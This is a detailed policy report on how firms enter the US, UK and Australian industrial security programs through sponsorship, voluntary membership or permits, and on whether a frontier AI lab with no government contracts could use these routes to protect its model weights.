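# Entering an industrial security program: contract sponsorship, voluntary membership and frontier AI labs

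## What industrial security programs do and how a firm enters one

An industrial security program is a government scheme for deciding which private firms may hold classified information and overseeing how they protect it. Information becomes classified when a government formally decides that its disclosure would harm national security. Companies hold a good deal of it because defence ministries pay them to design weapons and run networks, which they cannot do without access to it. The United States has the National Industrial Security Program (NISP) and Australia has the Defence Industry Security Program (DISP). In the United Kingdom, government departments grant Facility Security Clearance (FSC), formerly called List X.

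Industrial security programs aim to give a secret the same protection in a company's office as it would get in a ministry. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the American rulebook for contractors, calls for protection equivalent to what the executive branch gives its own classified information. According to the UK government's *Industrial Security* (2018), which is addressed to would-be contractors, a department that contracts out a job must satisfy itself that the company can do the work and protect the classified assets involved. The company then takes on a duty of protection that extends to its employees and agents. A central record of approved sites also spares departments from repeating expensive checks each time a contractor wins another classified contract.

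### Why governments clear firms as well as people

The most familiar kind of security clearance is the personnel clearance, the government's decision that a named person may see classified information up to a given level. Vetting a company's engineers does not establish who owns the company or whether its building and computer network could keep a thief out. Even if everyone on a project is trustworthy, the company may answer to an owner the government does not trust.

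Governments call the ownership problem foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI*, from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), counts a company as under FOCI whenever a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that might expose classified information or harm classified contracts, even if nobody has used that power. The UK government applied nearly the same test in 2018 and also collected every board member's personal details to judge whether the company was likely to be reliable.

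A facility clearance is the government's decision that a firm or site may hold or access classified information. Despite the name, American officials assess an "entity", which can be a corporation, a university, a sole proprietor or one part of a larger organisation, and they formally call their decision an entity eligibility determination. British officials clear individual sites. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024), a large supplier may need a separate clearance for each establishment where it keeps classified assets.

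Firm and personnel clearances depend on each other. The American entry rule, eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, requires a firm's senior manager, facility security officer and the official in charge of its insider threat program to hold personnel clearances before the firm can obtain its own. One employee may fill more than one of these posts. Other employees can be vetted at the same time as the firm, but they cannot see anything classified until both they and the firm are cleared. Even then, someone who already holds the information must judge that the employee needs it for a particular task, a test that officials in all three countries call need-to-know.

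Employees get clearance through their employer, not by applying on their own initiative. According to DCSA's *FAQs*, the company decides whether an employee will need access to carry out a classified contract, and the clearance generally lasts only while the employee stays with the cleared contractor and can reasonably expect to need it. Under American rules, a classified contract is any contract, license, agreement or grant whose performance requires access to classified information, even if the contract document itself is public.

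In the United States and the United Kingdom, a firm, like its employees, cannot apply for its own clearance. It needs a sponsor, which is a government body or an already cleared firm that requests the clearance. By making the request, the sponsor vouches that the government, or a friendly government, needs this firm for classified work. The security agency checks the firm's physical security and ownership itself. The lack of a sponsor is therefore not evidence of poor security, since a firm with excellent defences stays outside the program if it has no classified work. A sponsored firm with mediocre defences at least gets an assessment and a list of things to fix.

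### Classification levels

Governments grade classified information by the harm its disclosure could do, and they clear firms and people up to a grade. The table draws on the definitions in the eCFR manual, the UK government's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read* (2024) and the Australian Department of Defence's *Guide to Assessing and Protecting Official Information* (2025). Its last column gives the level at which a firm normally has to be in the program.

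| Country | Levels, lowest first, with the harm expected from disclosure | Where the program starts to bind a firm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | CONFIDENTIAL (damage to national security), SECRET (serious damage), TOP SECRET (exceptionally grave damage) | Access at any of the three levels |
| United Kingdom | OFFICIAL (moderate damage at most), SECRET (a threat to life or serious damage to security), TOP SECRET (information that directly supports national security and needs protection from all threats) | SECRET, or CONFIDENTIAL for foreign partners' material, held on the firm's premises |
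| Australia | OFFICIAL: Sensitive (limited damage), PROTECTED (moderate damage), SECRET (serious damage), TOP SECRET (exceptionally grave damage) | PROTECTED |

The labels do not match exactly between countries. Australia dropped CONFIDENTIAL when it revised its markings in 2018, while the United States still uses it. British officials see it only on material from abroad, which they treat like their own SECRET for clearance purposes. The Australian Department of Defence links some of its levels to the dollar value of damage to Defence assets, with $10 million to $100 million for OFFICIAL: Sensitive and $100 million to $10 billion for PROTECTED.

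Australian government sources differ on whether OFFICIAL: Sensitive counts as a security classification. It has formally been one since August 2023. But when the Australian Department of Defence tells firms who must join DISP, it equates "classified" with PROTECTED and above, and the Australian Government Style Manual's *Security classifications and protective markings* also separates OFFICIAL: Sensitive from the "security classified" markings. The lowest of the four DISP membership levels covers only OFFICIAL and OFFICIAL: Sensitive, so an Australian firm can belong to the program without accreditation for anything that would have required it to join.

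A company cannot classify its own trade secrets, however valuable they are. In the United States, only officials with written authority can decide to classify information in the first place. When contractors mark a new document as classified, they are applying a decision that an official has already made.

### Four questions about entry

How a firm enters one of these programs and how long it stays depend on who may start the process, what need someone must show, what checks follow, and what ends the firm's status.

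The three countries differ on who may start the process. Under the eCFR rule, an American contractor "cannot apply for its own entity eligibility determination". British clearance is "not available on request", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre* page, last updated in April 2026. An Australian firm applies to DISP itself, but that does not by itself mean that Australia's program is open and the other two are closed.

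A firm that can apply for itself may still have to justify what it asks for. An Australian applicant without a Defence contract, for example, has to demonstrate a business need for the membership levels it requests. The timing of the need also matters. Requiring a signed contract first would shut out any newcomer that has to read classified material to write a bid, and American and British officials both allow some clearances before a contract is awarded. For an outsider, how early and how speculative a need can be may matter more than who submits the application.

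The three countries run similar checks. Officials confirm that the firm legally exists in the country, examine its ownership and control, vet a few senior people, and assess the security of its premises and networks in proportion to what it will hold. The United States also requires a record of integrity and lawful business conduct, the United Kingdom requires at least half of the board to meet nationality and residence rules, and Australia checks whether the applicant is solvent and whether it has dealings with sanctioned regimes. A well-run company could pass many of these checks without doing any government work, which is partly why the need requirement is so decisive.

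A firm can lose its status through poor security or through no fault of its own. The UK Ministry of Defence lists loss of clearance, financial penalties, contract termination and prosecution among the possible results of poor security. American officials may also terminate a clearance simply because the contractor no longer needs access to classified information, and the contractor must then return the material or dispose of it as they instruct. Anyone who hopes to use the status as a permanent security regime for a company therefore has to explain why the company would always need that access.

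### Applying, joining and holding

Permission to apply to a program, a duty to join it, and authority to hold classified material are separate legal positions that are easy to confuse.

Permission to apply is the weakest of them. The Australian Department of Defence states that any Australian entity can apply for DISP membership, but it then assesses each applicant's eligibility and its suitability for the level it has chosen. The permission also doesn't oblige anyone to apply, so an Australian company with no interest in Defence work can ignore the program.

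Whether a firm must join a program depends on the work it does, and only partly on whether that work involves classified documents. DISP membership is mandatory for firms that transport weapons or provide security services at Defence bases, even if they never open a classified file. However, a firm that does classified work only inside Defence facilities, or only on Defence networks, is exempt. In the United Kingdom, a supplier can bid without clearance, but if the contract requires it to keep material at SECRET or above on its own site, it must be cleared before it can receive the contract. In each of these cases, the firm could avoid the duty by declining the work.

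Clearance is separate from authority to hold classified material, the status people most often mistake for it. In the United States, a favourable entity eligibility determination "does not convey authority to store classified information", according to the definition in the eCFR manual. The firm needs a separate approval of its ability to safeguard the material. An American company can therefore have a facility clearance but no classified material on its premises, because its staff read the material at a government site. A prime contractor (the firm that deals directly with the government) must have a clearance even when only its subcontractors will have access.

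Facility clearance in the United States means that a firm is eligible for access to classified information, whereas in Britain it is approval to keep such material on site. The UK Ministry of Defence grants it to suppliers that have a legitimate reason to keep assets above OFFICIAL on their own premises. During early contract talks, employees of an uncleared supplier may look at such material at the government's own establishment if they have the right individual clearance or screening.

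### Why the entry rule matters for frontier AI labs

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the most capable level. Its most valuable asset is probably its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable computers without having paid to train it, so foreign intelligence services have an obvious reason to steal them. Industrial security programs exist to resist theft by states. The UK Ministry of Defence gives "economic and state-sponsored espionage" as the reason why cleared suppliers need stronger controls than other firms. How much protection weights would need against such theft is a matter for separate technical standards. But a lab that sells its models to businesses and the public may do no classified work. In that case, no sponsor has a reason to put it forward, and its weights are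 not the kind of information the programs were set up to guard, because the lab made them itself and no official has classified them. Could contract sponsorship, voluntary membership or some other existing route bring a frontier AI lab with no government contracts into an industrial security program, and would the program then protect the weights?

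## The United States: a sponsor with a need for classified work

Section 117.9 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs entry to the American program. Paragraph (a)(10), which was still in force in the eCFR text of 17 July 2026, bars a firm from applying for its own clearance. A sponsor must request it instead, either a government contracting activity or a cleared contractor, which usually wants the firm as a subcontractor. A contracting activity is the part of an agency to which the agency's head has delegated broad authority over acquisitions. A foreign government can also act as one, so a firm may receive an American clearance to meet another country's need.

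A sponsor can only request a clearance. The decision lies with one of five "cognizant security agencies": the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles clearances for the Department of Defense and for the civilian agencies that have signed up to its services. Mallow (2022) counted 33 signatories to the program, including NASA and the Small Business Administration, in *Roadmap to Getting a Facility Clearance/FCL*, a DCSA briefing for businesses. Once one security agency has cleared a firm, the others are not supposed to repeat the process.

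The sponsor may act at any stage of a contract or agreement where the firm needs classified access to take part, including the competition before an award. A firm bidding on a solicitation with no classified documents doesn't need that access yet, and can often bid without a clearance, according to Jones in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide on the job board ClearedJobs.Net. Jones also notes that, elsewhere in the manual, prime contractors are required to ask the security agency to start the process if a prospective subcontractor for classified work has no clearance.

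### The need and the other conditions

Under paragraph (c)(1), a firm must need access to classified information in connection with a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign government. The security agency must also judge that the access is consistent with national security. A bank's wish to read intelligence reports about hackers is not a government requirement, even if the bank has good reasons for wanting them.

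The other eight conditions in paragraph (c) concern the firm itself. It must be located in the United States and exist under the law of the country, a state, a territory or a recognised tribe. Besides the record of integrity and the three cleared officers, it needs enough cleared staff to run its security program, and none of the three officers may be banned from government contracts. Foreign ownership, control or influence disqualifies a firm only if the agency finds it so strong that a clearance would be inconsistent with the national interest. The agency can also turn down a firm that it considers an unacceptable risk, and it can add requirements of its own, so meeting the other conditions does not entitle a firm to a clearance.

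A firm must meet all nine conditions to keep a clearance as well as to get one. A cleared firm that no longer needs access therefore stops qualifying, however well it protects the classified information it holds.

### Access, not purchase, as the trigger

The term "classified contract" covers contracts, licenses, agreements and grants, as well as the bids, quotations and negotiations that come before them and the activity that follows them. It also covers a contracting activity's other programs or projects that require a contractor to have access to classified information.

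Section 117.2(a)(4) lists cooperative research and development agreements among the agreements the manual covers. Under these agreements, a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment, facilities or intellectual property but cannot give the partner money, though the partner may contribute its own. Although the government buys nothing, the agreement creates a need for access if the partner's engineers have to see classified data to do their share of the research, and a sponsor can then ask for the firm's clearance. Similarly, an AI lab's agreement to let a government body test its models would support a clearance request only if the lab's own staff needed classified information to carry it out.

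A contract can count even when the work requires no classified knowledge. The manual defines access as the ability and opportunity to gain such knowledge, so the definition also covers jobs where reasonable physical measures cannot stop workers from seeing or overhearing classified information. An electrician rewiring an office where analysts discuss classified work might be an example.

A government purchase does not by itself create a need for access to classified information. A company can sell the Pentagon a great deal of ordinary software without meeting this condition, and requirements for background checks or entry to a base do not meet it either. Mallow cites an executive order that bars anyone from requesting or granting eligibility solely to let an employee move around a controlled area more easily. According to Jones, DCSA stops processing a firm when it finds that the contract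 requires only this sort of permission.

The wide definition is of limited help to an outsider. Section 117.2(a)(4) also covers classified information that the government furnishes to a contractor outside any contract, license, certificate or grant, but the manual defines a "contractor" as an entity that already has a favourable determination. Read literally, the clause adds to the duties of firms already in the program without creating a new way to enter it. The sponsor must still be a contracting activity or a cleared firm, and the forms it fills in are designed for cases where there is a contract. Separate rules govern permits for access to nuclear data and the classified critical infrastructure protection program (CCIPP), through which the Department of Homeland Security shares classified information with selected private organisations.

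### From request to clearance

Suppose a forty-person company in Ohio writes software that picks out submarine noise in sonar recordings. A Navy contracting office is holding a competition to upgrade its sonar, and the performance figures that bidders must meet are SECRET. The company cannot write a serious bid without seeing them, so the office agrees to sponsor it.

The office files its request in the National Industrial Security System (NISS), DCSA's online system for overseeing contractors. Since there is no contract yet, Mallow lists four things the office has to supply: the solicitation's number and dates, the level of classification, written authorisation confirming that bidders need classified access before the award, and a pre-award DD Form 254. This form specifies what classified information a contractor will handle and the requirements for protecting it. For a company that had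 already won the contract, the office would send the contract's DD Form 254, the statement of work, and written authorisation for any security requirements beyond the manual's.

DCSA's Facility Clearance Branch then checks that the need is genuine. A request can fail this check because it shows no obvious need for classified access or because the solicitation requires no access before award. These are two of the five main reasons for rejection in Mallow's briefing. The other three are faults in the paperwork, such as a DD Form 254 that contradicts the request.

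If the branch accepts the request, it sends the Ohio company a welcome email and the clock starts. The company has until Day 20 to upload its documents. It needs a digital certificate to log in, and it should already have a CAGE code, an identifying number for government suppliers. Its package includes

- its legal and governance documents, which must agree with its entries in public registers
- a chart of its owners, up to whoever controls the ultimate parent company
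- Standard Form 328, on which it declares its foreign interests
- a list of its key management personnel
- written appointments of a facility security officer and an insider threat official, both of them employees and US citizens.

The list of key managers can be longer than a founder expects because it includes officials who hold a majority interest and anyone else with direct or indirect authority to influence how the company is run. Jones reads this as covering a silent investor with a veto on the board. DCSA decides which of these people need clearances, and the board passes a formal resolution excluding the others from classified information.

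After DCSA approves the package, the managers who need clearances have until Day 45 to submit their background questionnaires and fingerprints. Jones warns that weekends and holidays count towards both deadlines. Meanwhile, the company can nominate the engineers who will write the bid, and DCSA processes them alongside the firm.

The company's last deadline is day 45, which does not apply to DCSA. DCSA issues the company's clearance only after the managers' clearances come through, DCSA completes its own vetting and settles any foreign ownership problem, and an industrial security representative holds an orientation meeting with the company. The government pays to process the company and its people, so the company pays only to comply with the manual.

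The Ohio company may well miss the competition. DCSA publishes no average processing time, and Jones quotes the agency as "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables". For subcontractors, at least, the clearance process can continue even if it won't finish in time for the bid that prompted it.

### Interim, limited and ended clearances

Paragraph (h) allows a security agency to issue an interim determination while the full investigations are under way. The agency has sole discretion, and section 117.9 sets no criteria for the decision. Jones takes the conditions used in practice from a 2021 DCSA handbook: the firm has no unresolved foreign ownership, its key managers hold at least interim clearances, and the orientation meeting has taken place. If the firm cannot or will not finish the process, the agency withdraws the interim determination.

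An interim determination saves time, whereas a limited one, under paragraph (m), narrows what the firm may see. It covers a single, narrowly defined "contract, agreement, or circumstance" and only the classified information of the contracting activity that asked for it. A cleared company cannot sponsor a firm for this. The contracting activity has to describe a compelling need, explain why the clearance should be limited and formally accept the risk. The security agency confirms the clearance to that contracting activity alone, and ends it when the need for that particular information is over. (Limited determinations for firms with unresolved foreign ownership follow another section of the manual.)

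The word "circumstance" makes this the most flexible clearance in section 117.9, because an agency could use the clearance for a one-off disclosure that fits no standard contract. But the firm still has to meet the usual conditions, an official has to sign off on the risk, and each new use needs a new request.

An ordinary clearance has no expiry date. The security agency may end one for lack of need under paragraph (n)(1), but it must first consult the contracting activities concerned. The contractor can also request termination. Because the rule uses "may", a firm between classified contracts does not lose its clearance automatically. But if the Ohio company lost the sonar competition and found no other sponsor, it would have no reason to give DCSA for keeping its clearance.

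DCSA can revoke the clearance of a firm that is unable or unwilling to protect classified information. Less severely, it can invalidate the clearance, which stops the firm from bidding on or receiving new classified contracts but lets it continue existing ones if the customer agrees. Jones, citing DCSA's budget papers, reports that the agency invalidated 24 clearances in fiscal 2025 and revoked none.

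### Why the government keeps the first move

Section 117.9 gives no reason for the ban on self-application, but neighbouring provisions suggest one. Section 117.10(a)(5) requires contractors to keep their requests for personnel clearances to the minimum needed for efficient work, and forbids using them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". A contractor can request an investigation before a recruit starts work only if the recruit has accepted a written offer and will start within 45 days of becoming eligible. Section 117.9(a)(9) bars a firm from using its own clearance in advertising, although it may advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance.

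These provisions treat clearance as a means of getting particular government work done. If firms could apply whenever they liked, many would presumably do so to look trustworthy or to prepare for future contracts, and the government would pay to investigate people who might never see classified information. Cost was a concern from the start. President George H. W. Bush ordered work on a single industrial security program in 1990 to improve protection and save money (Federal Register 2020).

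DCSA must also inspect every cleared firm. According to Jones, it covers about 49% of the 9,370 facilities that require an annual assessment. DCSA officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for each year a review is delayed. DCSA therefore has good reason not to want thousands of applicants with no classified work.

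These reasons support a requirement of need better than they support the ban on firms applying for themselves. A firm could be allowed to make its own case, as an Australian firm does, and still be turned away if it had no need. Under the ban, an official or a cleared company confirms the need from the outset, so DCSA doesn't have to sort through unconfirmed claims. But a firm with a good case can't proceed if its potential sponsors are too busy to act.

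### Clearance to win work, work to win clearance

According to the Department of Commerce's *Industrial Security Program* page, only companies with an active facility clearance may receive classified contracts. Small firms have long complained that they cannot meet this requirement without already having classified work. That is not entirely accurate, because a sponsor can request a clearance during the competition for a contract. In practice, this depends on an official producing a DD Form 254 early enough.

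The form seldom arrives before the award, according to companies of all sizes interviewed for MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025). MITRE, a research organisation, carried out the study under a government contract between July and November 2025. Nine interviewees thought that officials did not understand how to fill in the form. One described writing it for its government customer and then correcting four to six drafts over weeks or months.

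Six interviewees told MITRE that contracting offices were unprepared to sponsor firms or did not know how. Some contracting officers were too busy, some had no training, and others preferred to leave sponsorship to prime contractors. That gives prime contractors considerable power, because they then choose which small companies enter the program.

Interviewees considered sponsorship by a prime contractor faster, because cleared companies know the process better than officials who may be doing it for the first time. A prime can also help the newcomer improve its security. But smaller firms said that primes have an incentive to pick subcontractors who already hold clearances. They also accepted lower margins as subcontractors, and they worried that a sponsor could get access to their proprietary information. That worry alone could deter a firm whose main asset is its intellectual property from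 joining.

Even a cleared firm may have to send staff to a government reading room to see a solicitation if it has no approval to store classified material, and the staff need permission to use the room. One manufacturer told MITRE that it was missing from bidders' lists because it had no cleared staff, and had no cleared staff because it had no classified contract.

The study is good evidence of how companies experience the process, but weaker evidence of how often it shuts them out. MITRE's researchers heard from 105 organisations, although MITRE presents the findings as the experience of 6,734 companies. Of the 105, 35 were security service providers or trade bodies speaking for thousands of others, and only five were "nontraditional" defence contractors, the newcomers who are the report's main concern. Companies that want quicker clearances also have an interest in describing the present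 system as slow. Respondents were divided over who should sponsor them. In the questionnaires, 60% of the academic institutions but only 30% of small and medium-sized businesses wanted the government as their main or only sponsor.

Still, the companies' account fits the text of the rule. MITRE concluded that the problems it found came mostly from how officials carry out law and basic policy, and rarely from gaps in either. Section 117.9 already permits sponsorship before award, so a contracting office could break the circle now without changing the regulation.

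### How many requests come back

Paperwork is a large obstacle even for firms that have a sponsor. In early 2023, DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and Facility Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (2023) put the rejection rate at 53% for sponsorship packages, which the sponsor submits, and at 70% for the packages that firms submit for a first clearance or an upgrade. Sponsorship packages went through review 1.93 times on average, and firms' packages 2.5 times. The agency wanted to cut both averages to about 1.1 and both rejection rates to 15%.

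To remedy this, DCSA became stricter about resubmitted packages from 1 March 2023. It returns an incomplete package with a list of faults and a deadline. If the package comes back with the same faults, DCSA removes it from the queue. A sponsor whose package is removed must make a new request, while a firm must submit a new package but keeps its sponsorship.

Jones reports that DCSA's December 2025 newsletter put the volume at roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year, with 67% returned because something was missing or incomplete. Jones cautions against reading this as an improvement on the earlier 70%, because the newer figure combines types of package that the 2023 notice separated and counts returns rather than rejections. The newsletter attributed the returns to problems with ownership charts, answers about foreign interests, and lists of managers that contradicted the firm's own governance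 documents. Many companies had sent a chart of their staff instead of their owners.

Government interviewees similarly told MITRE that more than half of first submissions had errors or gaps. Companies did not dispute this, but complained that DCSA points out only a few mistakes at a time and raises more once those are corrected.

A returned package means a delay, not a refusal. According to Jones, DCSA's budget papers show 1,132 clearances issued in fiscal 2025 and 247 cases pending, down from 307 and 482 in earlier counts. The wait can be much longer for firms with complicated ownership. MITRE found that reviewing and mitigating foreign ownership commonly takes 40 weeks or more.

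None of these figures includes the firms that never found a sponsor, because a firm without one has no package to submit.

### Changes and proposals in 2025 and 2026

The ban on self-application remains in place despite the recent push to bring new companies into defence work. Jones finds that paragraph (a)(10) has not been amended since the manual took effect in February 2021. One proposed amendment to the manual has been awaiting a final decision since December 2023.

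MITRE does not propose lifting the ban either. It mainly recommends that officials complete the DD Form 254 for every classified acquisition by the time they release the solicitation, and that DCSA not push these early requests to the back of the queue. It also wants contracting offices to sponsor more small and nontraditional companies directly, perhaps within ten business days of receiving a company's details. Another proposal would in effect let a firm return within five years of a break without a full new investigation, which would make it less damaging to lose a clearance for lack of need. These are recommendations to the Department of Defense, not adopted policy, but MITRE ties them to late-2025 speeches in which Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, called for less reliance on large prime contractors.

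The Department of Defense's *Enhanced Security Program to Support the DoD Innovation Initiative* (2022) already provides a way to give some outsiders access to classified information without their employers joining the NISP as cleared facilities. Officials can use it to hold classified conversations with experts or senior leaders from uncleared companies. None of the companies that MITRE interviewed had heard of the program. When the researchers explained it, companies liked the idea but saw little value in it, because it stops at SECRET and most of the work that interested them was TOP SECRET. MITRE recommends raising that limit and letting a few employees of an uncleared firm use the program to read and answer classified solicitations. The firm would receive sponsorship as soon as it made the shortlist. Of all the proposals, this one deals most directly with the circular requirement, because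 a firm could compete for classified work before seeking its clearance.

Other changes concern the paperwork. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has paid two companies to develop TurboFCL, software that guides a firm through its clearance package in plain English and checks it for errors. MITRE expected prototypes in December 2025 and a pilot in 2026. DCSA is also replacing NISS, but Jones reports that the part for facility clearances is not due until fiscal 2028. Better software might well reduce the share of packages that are returned, but firms would still need a sponsor.

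At least one agency has tried to get sponsors to commit in advance. An official of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, told ExecutiveGov that bidders on one of its contracts had to name two small businesses that they would sponsor for clearance in the first year if they won. The official said that the bidders did not object and that the agency had the names. The official called this a win but said it remained to be seen how the arrangement would go.

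## American routes to classified information outside the sponsorship rule

A company without a sponsor cannot get an American facility clearance, but its people may still be able to see classified information. The Department of Homeland Security shares classified information about hackers with companies that run essential services, through the classified critical infrastructure protection program (CCIPP). Any agency can give a named individual access to information under its own control. A company can also apply to the Department of Energy for a permit to get classified nuclear data for its business.

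Membership of an industrial security program involves a check on the firm's own security as well as access to classified information. The American routes differ a great deal on whether the government makes that check. An official can, for example, tell a visitor a secret in a government office without ever seeing where the visitor works. The existence of these routes therefore doesn't by itself show that the United States already has something like Australia's voluntary membership.

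### Homeland Security and critical infrastructure

Intelligence that would help a power company stop hackers from cutting off a city's electricity may be classified. In Executive Order 13636 of 2013, the White House gave officials 120 days to set up procedures for extending the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services program to every critical infrastructure sector. Under the program, the government supplied classified threat information to eligible companies and to firms that sold them security services. The order also required the Secretary of Homeland Security to speed up clearances for suitable employees of infrastructure owners and operators.

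CCIPP rests on the White House's *Executive Order 13691* (2015). President Obama used it to encourage companies to form information sharing and analysis organisations, whose members exchange warnings about cyberattacks. These groups can form around an industry, a region or "any other affinity". Homeland Security's cybersecurity centre may sign voluntary agreements with them, and the Secretary decides whether a group or its members qualify for any clearances they need under the agreements.

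Obama also amended the 1993 order that established the NISP, making Homeland Security responsible for the part of the manual that covers this kind of sharing. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, later revised the NISP's governing directive to add Homeland Security to the cognizant security agencies. CCIPP is therefore part of the NISP, although it relies on voluntary agreements and doesn't require the government to buy anything.

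Section 117.22 of the eCFR manual, on CCIPP, is only a few sentences long. It authorises the Secretary to clear people and share classified information with "certain private sectors or non-federal partners" for cybersecurity. These partners therefore need access to protect infrastructure from hackers rather than to perform a contract. The section mentions neither a sponsor nor an application procedure. A company can presumably join a sharing group and tell the department it is interested, but the order gives nobody a legal right to take part, and the Secretary chooses the participants.

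If government analysts learned how a foreign intelligence service gets into the control systems of water companies, Homeland Security could grant a security clearance to a water company's head of network security and brief her at a government office. She could then have the vulnerable equipment replaced.

Her company would gain useful knowledge but little official status. Under the manual, a favourable CCIPP decision is not equivalent to a facility clearance and does not meet the requirements for other agencies to accept it as one. The Navy, for example, could not rely on it if it later wanted the company for work that required a clearance. Like a facility clearance, the decision does not authorize the company to store classified documents.

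The company would also do less security work than a defence contractor, which needs its own facility security officer (FSO). Under section 117.22, Homeland Security generally assumes "security responsibilities similar to those of an FSO", and the company must cooperate with the department's officials so that it complies with the manual. This probably makes CCIPP easier to join for a company that has never handled classified information. The drawback is that the company has less reason to build its own security staff.

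The Secretary may inspect and monitor facilities under the program, or arrange for the Department of Defense or the CIA to do so. But a water company whose staff read everything at a government office has no classified material on site to inspect. The order also gives agencies no new authority to regulate the security of critical infrastructure. If the Oregon company ignored the briefing and left its pumps exposed, CCIPP would give Homeland Security no power to make it protect them. Under CCIPP the department can help a company defend itself, but it does not certify that the company's defences are good enough.

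Section 117.22 was still in force in July 2026. Neither it nor the order lists the participating sectors, gives the number of participants, or mentions AI developers or data centres. The rules therefore do not show how much Homeland Security uses the program or whether it has brought in any AI company. The phrase "any other affinity" is broad enough for AI developers to form a sharing group, but an agreement with the department would still have to promote the security of critical infrastructure, a condition that any proposal to extend CCIPP to AI labs would have to address.

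### Access for a named individual

Section 117.2(b)(1) of the manual leaves agencies free to grant access to classified information under their control to "any individual designated by them". These grants fall outside the NISP. Agencies make them under executive orders on personnel clearances and classification, the Atomic Energy Act, Executive Order 13691 and their own disclosure policies. Executive Order 13691 is also the order behind CCIPP, so the two routes may overlap when Homeland Security clears a particular person. The Department of Defense appears to use the same freedom on a standing basis through its little-known Enhanced Security Program, which is for experts and leaders from uncleared companies.

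The agency starts by choosing someone. The manual does not govern these grants, so it sets no test of need for them, but its definition of an "authorized person" suggests that the usual conditions are eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. The task that creates the need does not have to be work for the person's employer. For example, an agency might want a chemist's opinion on a seized sample and have no interest in the chemist's employer.

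The employer gains no status from the arrangement, whereas even a limited entity determination would give it some. If an agency briefs the head of a chip maker on a plot to steal its designs, the company cannot store the classified documents or sponsor a supplier for clearance. Its head can order tighter security but cannot tell uncleared engineers the classified reasons for it.

Direct access is the least like voluntary membership of these routes, because the company does not join anything and neither it nor its chief executive has a right to apply. The agency assesses the chief executive herself, and it does not need to inspect her company's locks or computer network if she reads everything in a government office.

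### Permits for classified nuclear data

The rules for nuclear information are different because the law classifies it by subject. Restricted Data means all data on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that officials have declassified or removed from the category, so the definition also covers data that a private company produces. A company planning a reactor for commercial customers may therefore need or generate classified data without doing any work for the government.

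*Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976), Part 725 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, provides for companies outside the sponsorship rule. Its stated purpose is to give access to people who need Restricted Data "applicable to civil uses of atomic energy" in a business, trade or profession. The permits do not cover Top Secret information or weapons data.

Part 725 requires permit holders to follow any rules that the Department of Energy issues to strengthen free competition. The department issues the permits under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which *Zero-Based Regulating* (Department of Energy, 2026) quotes as also aiming to "encourage scientific and industrial progress". Part 725 does not give the history of the permits, but the government presumably thought that a civilian nuclear industry would struggle to develop if only the government's own contractors could read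 the classified technical literature.

An applicant needs no sponsor. It sends Form 378 to the Department of Energy in triplicate, with its directors' names and citizenship, details of any foreign control and an account of how it might use the data. Employers apply on behalf of their staff, while self-employed consultants can apply for themselves. Foreign citizens and companies incorporated abroad are ineligible, as are organisations controlled by certain countries on an export-control list or by those countries' citizens or companies.

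An applicant must show that it needs the data, whereas a firm seeking a facility clearance must be needed by a government. For most Confidential data, a "potential use or application" in the applicant's business is enough. For Secret data, the applicant must show an actual need by describing specific projects, which can include studies it has planned but not begun.

Suppose a start-up in Tennessee is considering enriching uranium with centrifuges. Enrichment data has stricter access conditions than most other categories. The start-up must have the technical, managerial and financial qualifications to be potentially capable of significant work in the field, and it must be free of foreign ownership, control or influence. If it only wants to find out whether the business would suit it, it can request summary information on the technology's progress and potential. When it proposes to take a significant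 part in developing or building a plant, it can request detailed information on design and operation. It can therefore study the business before committing itself, though the department may refuse any permit for reasons of security or the public interest.

The start-up would pay $25,000 for a permit covering the detailed information. It would also pay the department's charges for clearing its employees, which the government covers for NISP contractors. In return for access, it would have to license its relevant patents to the government at reasonable royalties and let the government use its proprietary technical data on similar terms. The department could extend those rights to other companies, including foreign ones. The start-up would also report its results quarterly and open its experimental equipment to inspection. These special terms apply to isotope separation, not to permits in general,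 but a firm that depends on its trade secrets might find them harder to accept than the security rules.

A permit normally lasts two years, and each renewal requires a complete new application. The department can revoke it for false statements or rule violations. A holder that no longer needs the data for its business should ask the department to end the permit, so the permit, like a facility clearance, depends on a continuing need.

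### What a permit holder has to protect

Even with a permit, each employee needs a personnel clearance of the kind the Department of Energy uses for nuclear data before reading any classified information. The manual's definitions indicate that an "L" authorisation would be enough for Confidential Restricted Data, while Secret Restricted Data would require a "Q" authorisation, which involves a deeper background investigation.

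The company's premises need approval too, under part 1016 of Title 10. A permit holder that has to handle or store Restricted Data at any location must promptly request a security facility approval for it. The request includes a security plan, the scope of the classified work and the highest classification of the data. Under section 1016.9, reproduced in FindLaw's *Processing security facility approval*, the department surveys the facility and grants approval if it finds that doing so would be consistent with national security. Otherwise, it withholds approval until the company has carried out the survey's recommendations or obtained a waiver.

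The company must also submit its safeguarding procedures and train its staff. According to FindLaw's *Submission of procedures by access permit holder*, employees with access must understand who may classify information and how to mark and protect documents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Restricted Data while in use* requires that classified documents in use stay under the direct control of someone with both the right clearance and a need to know.

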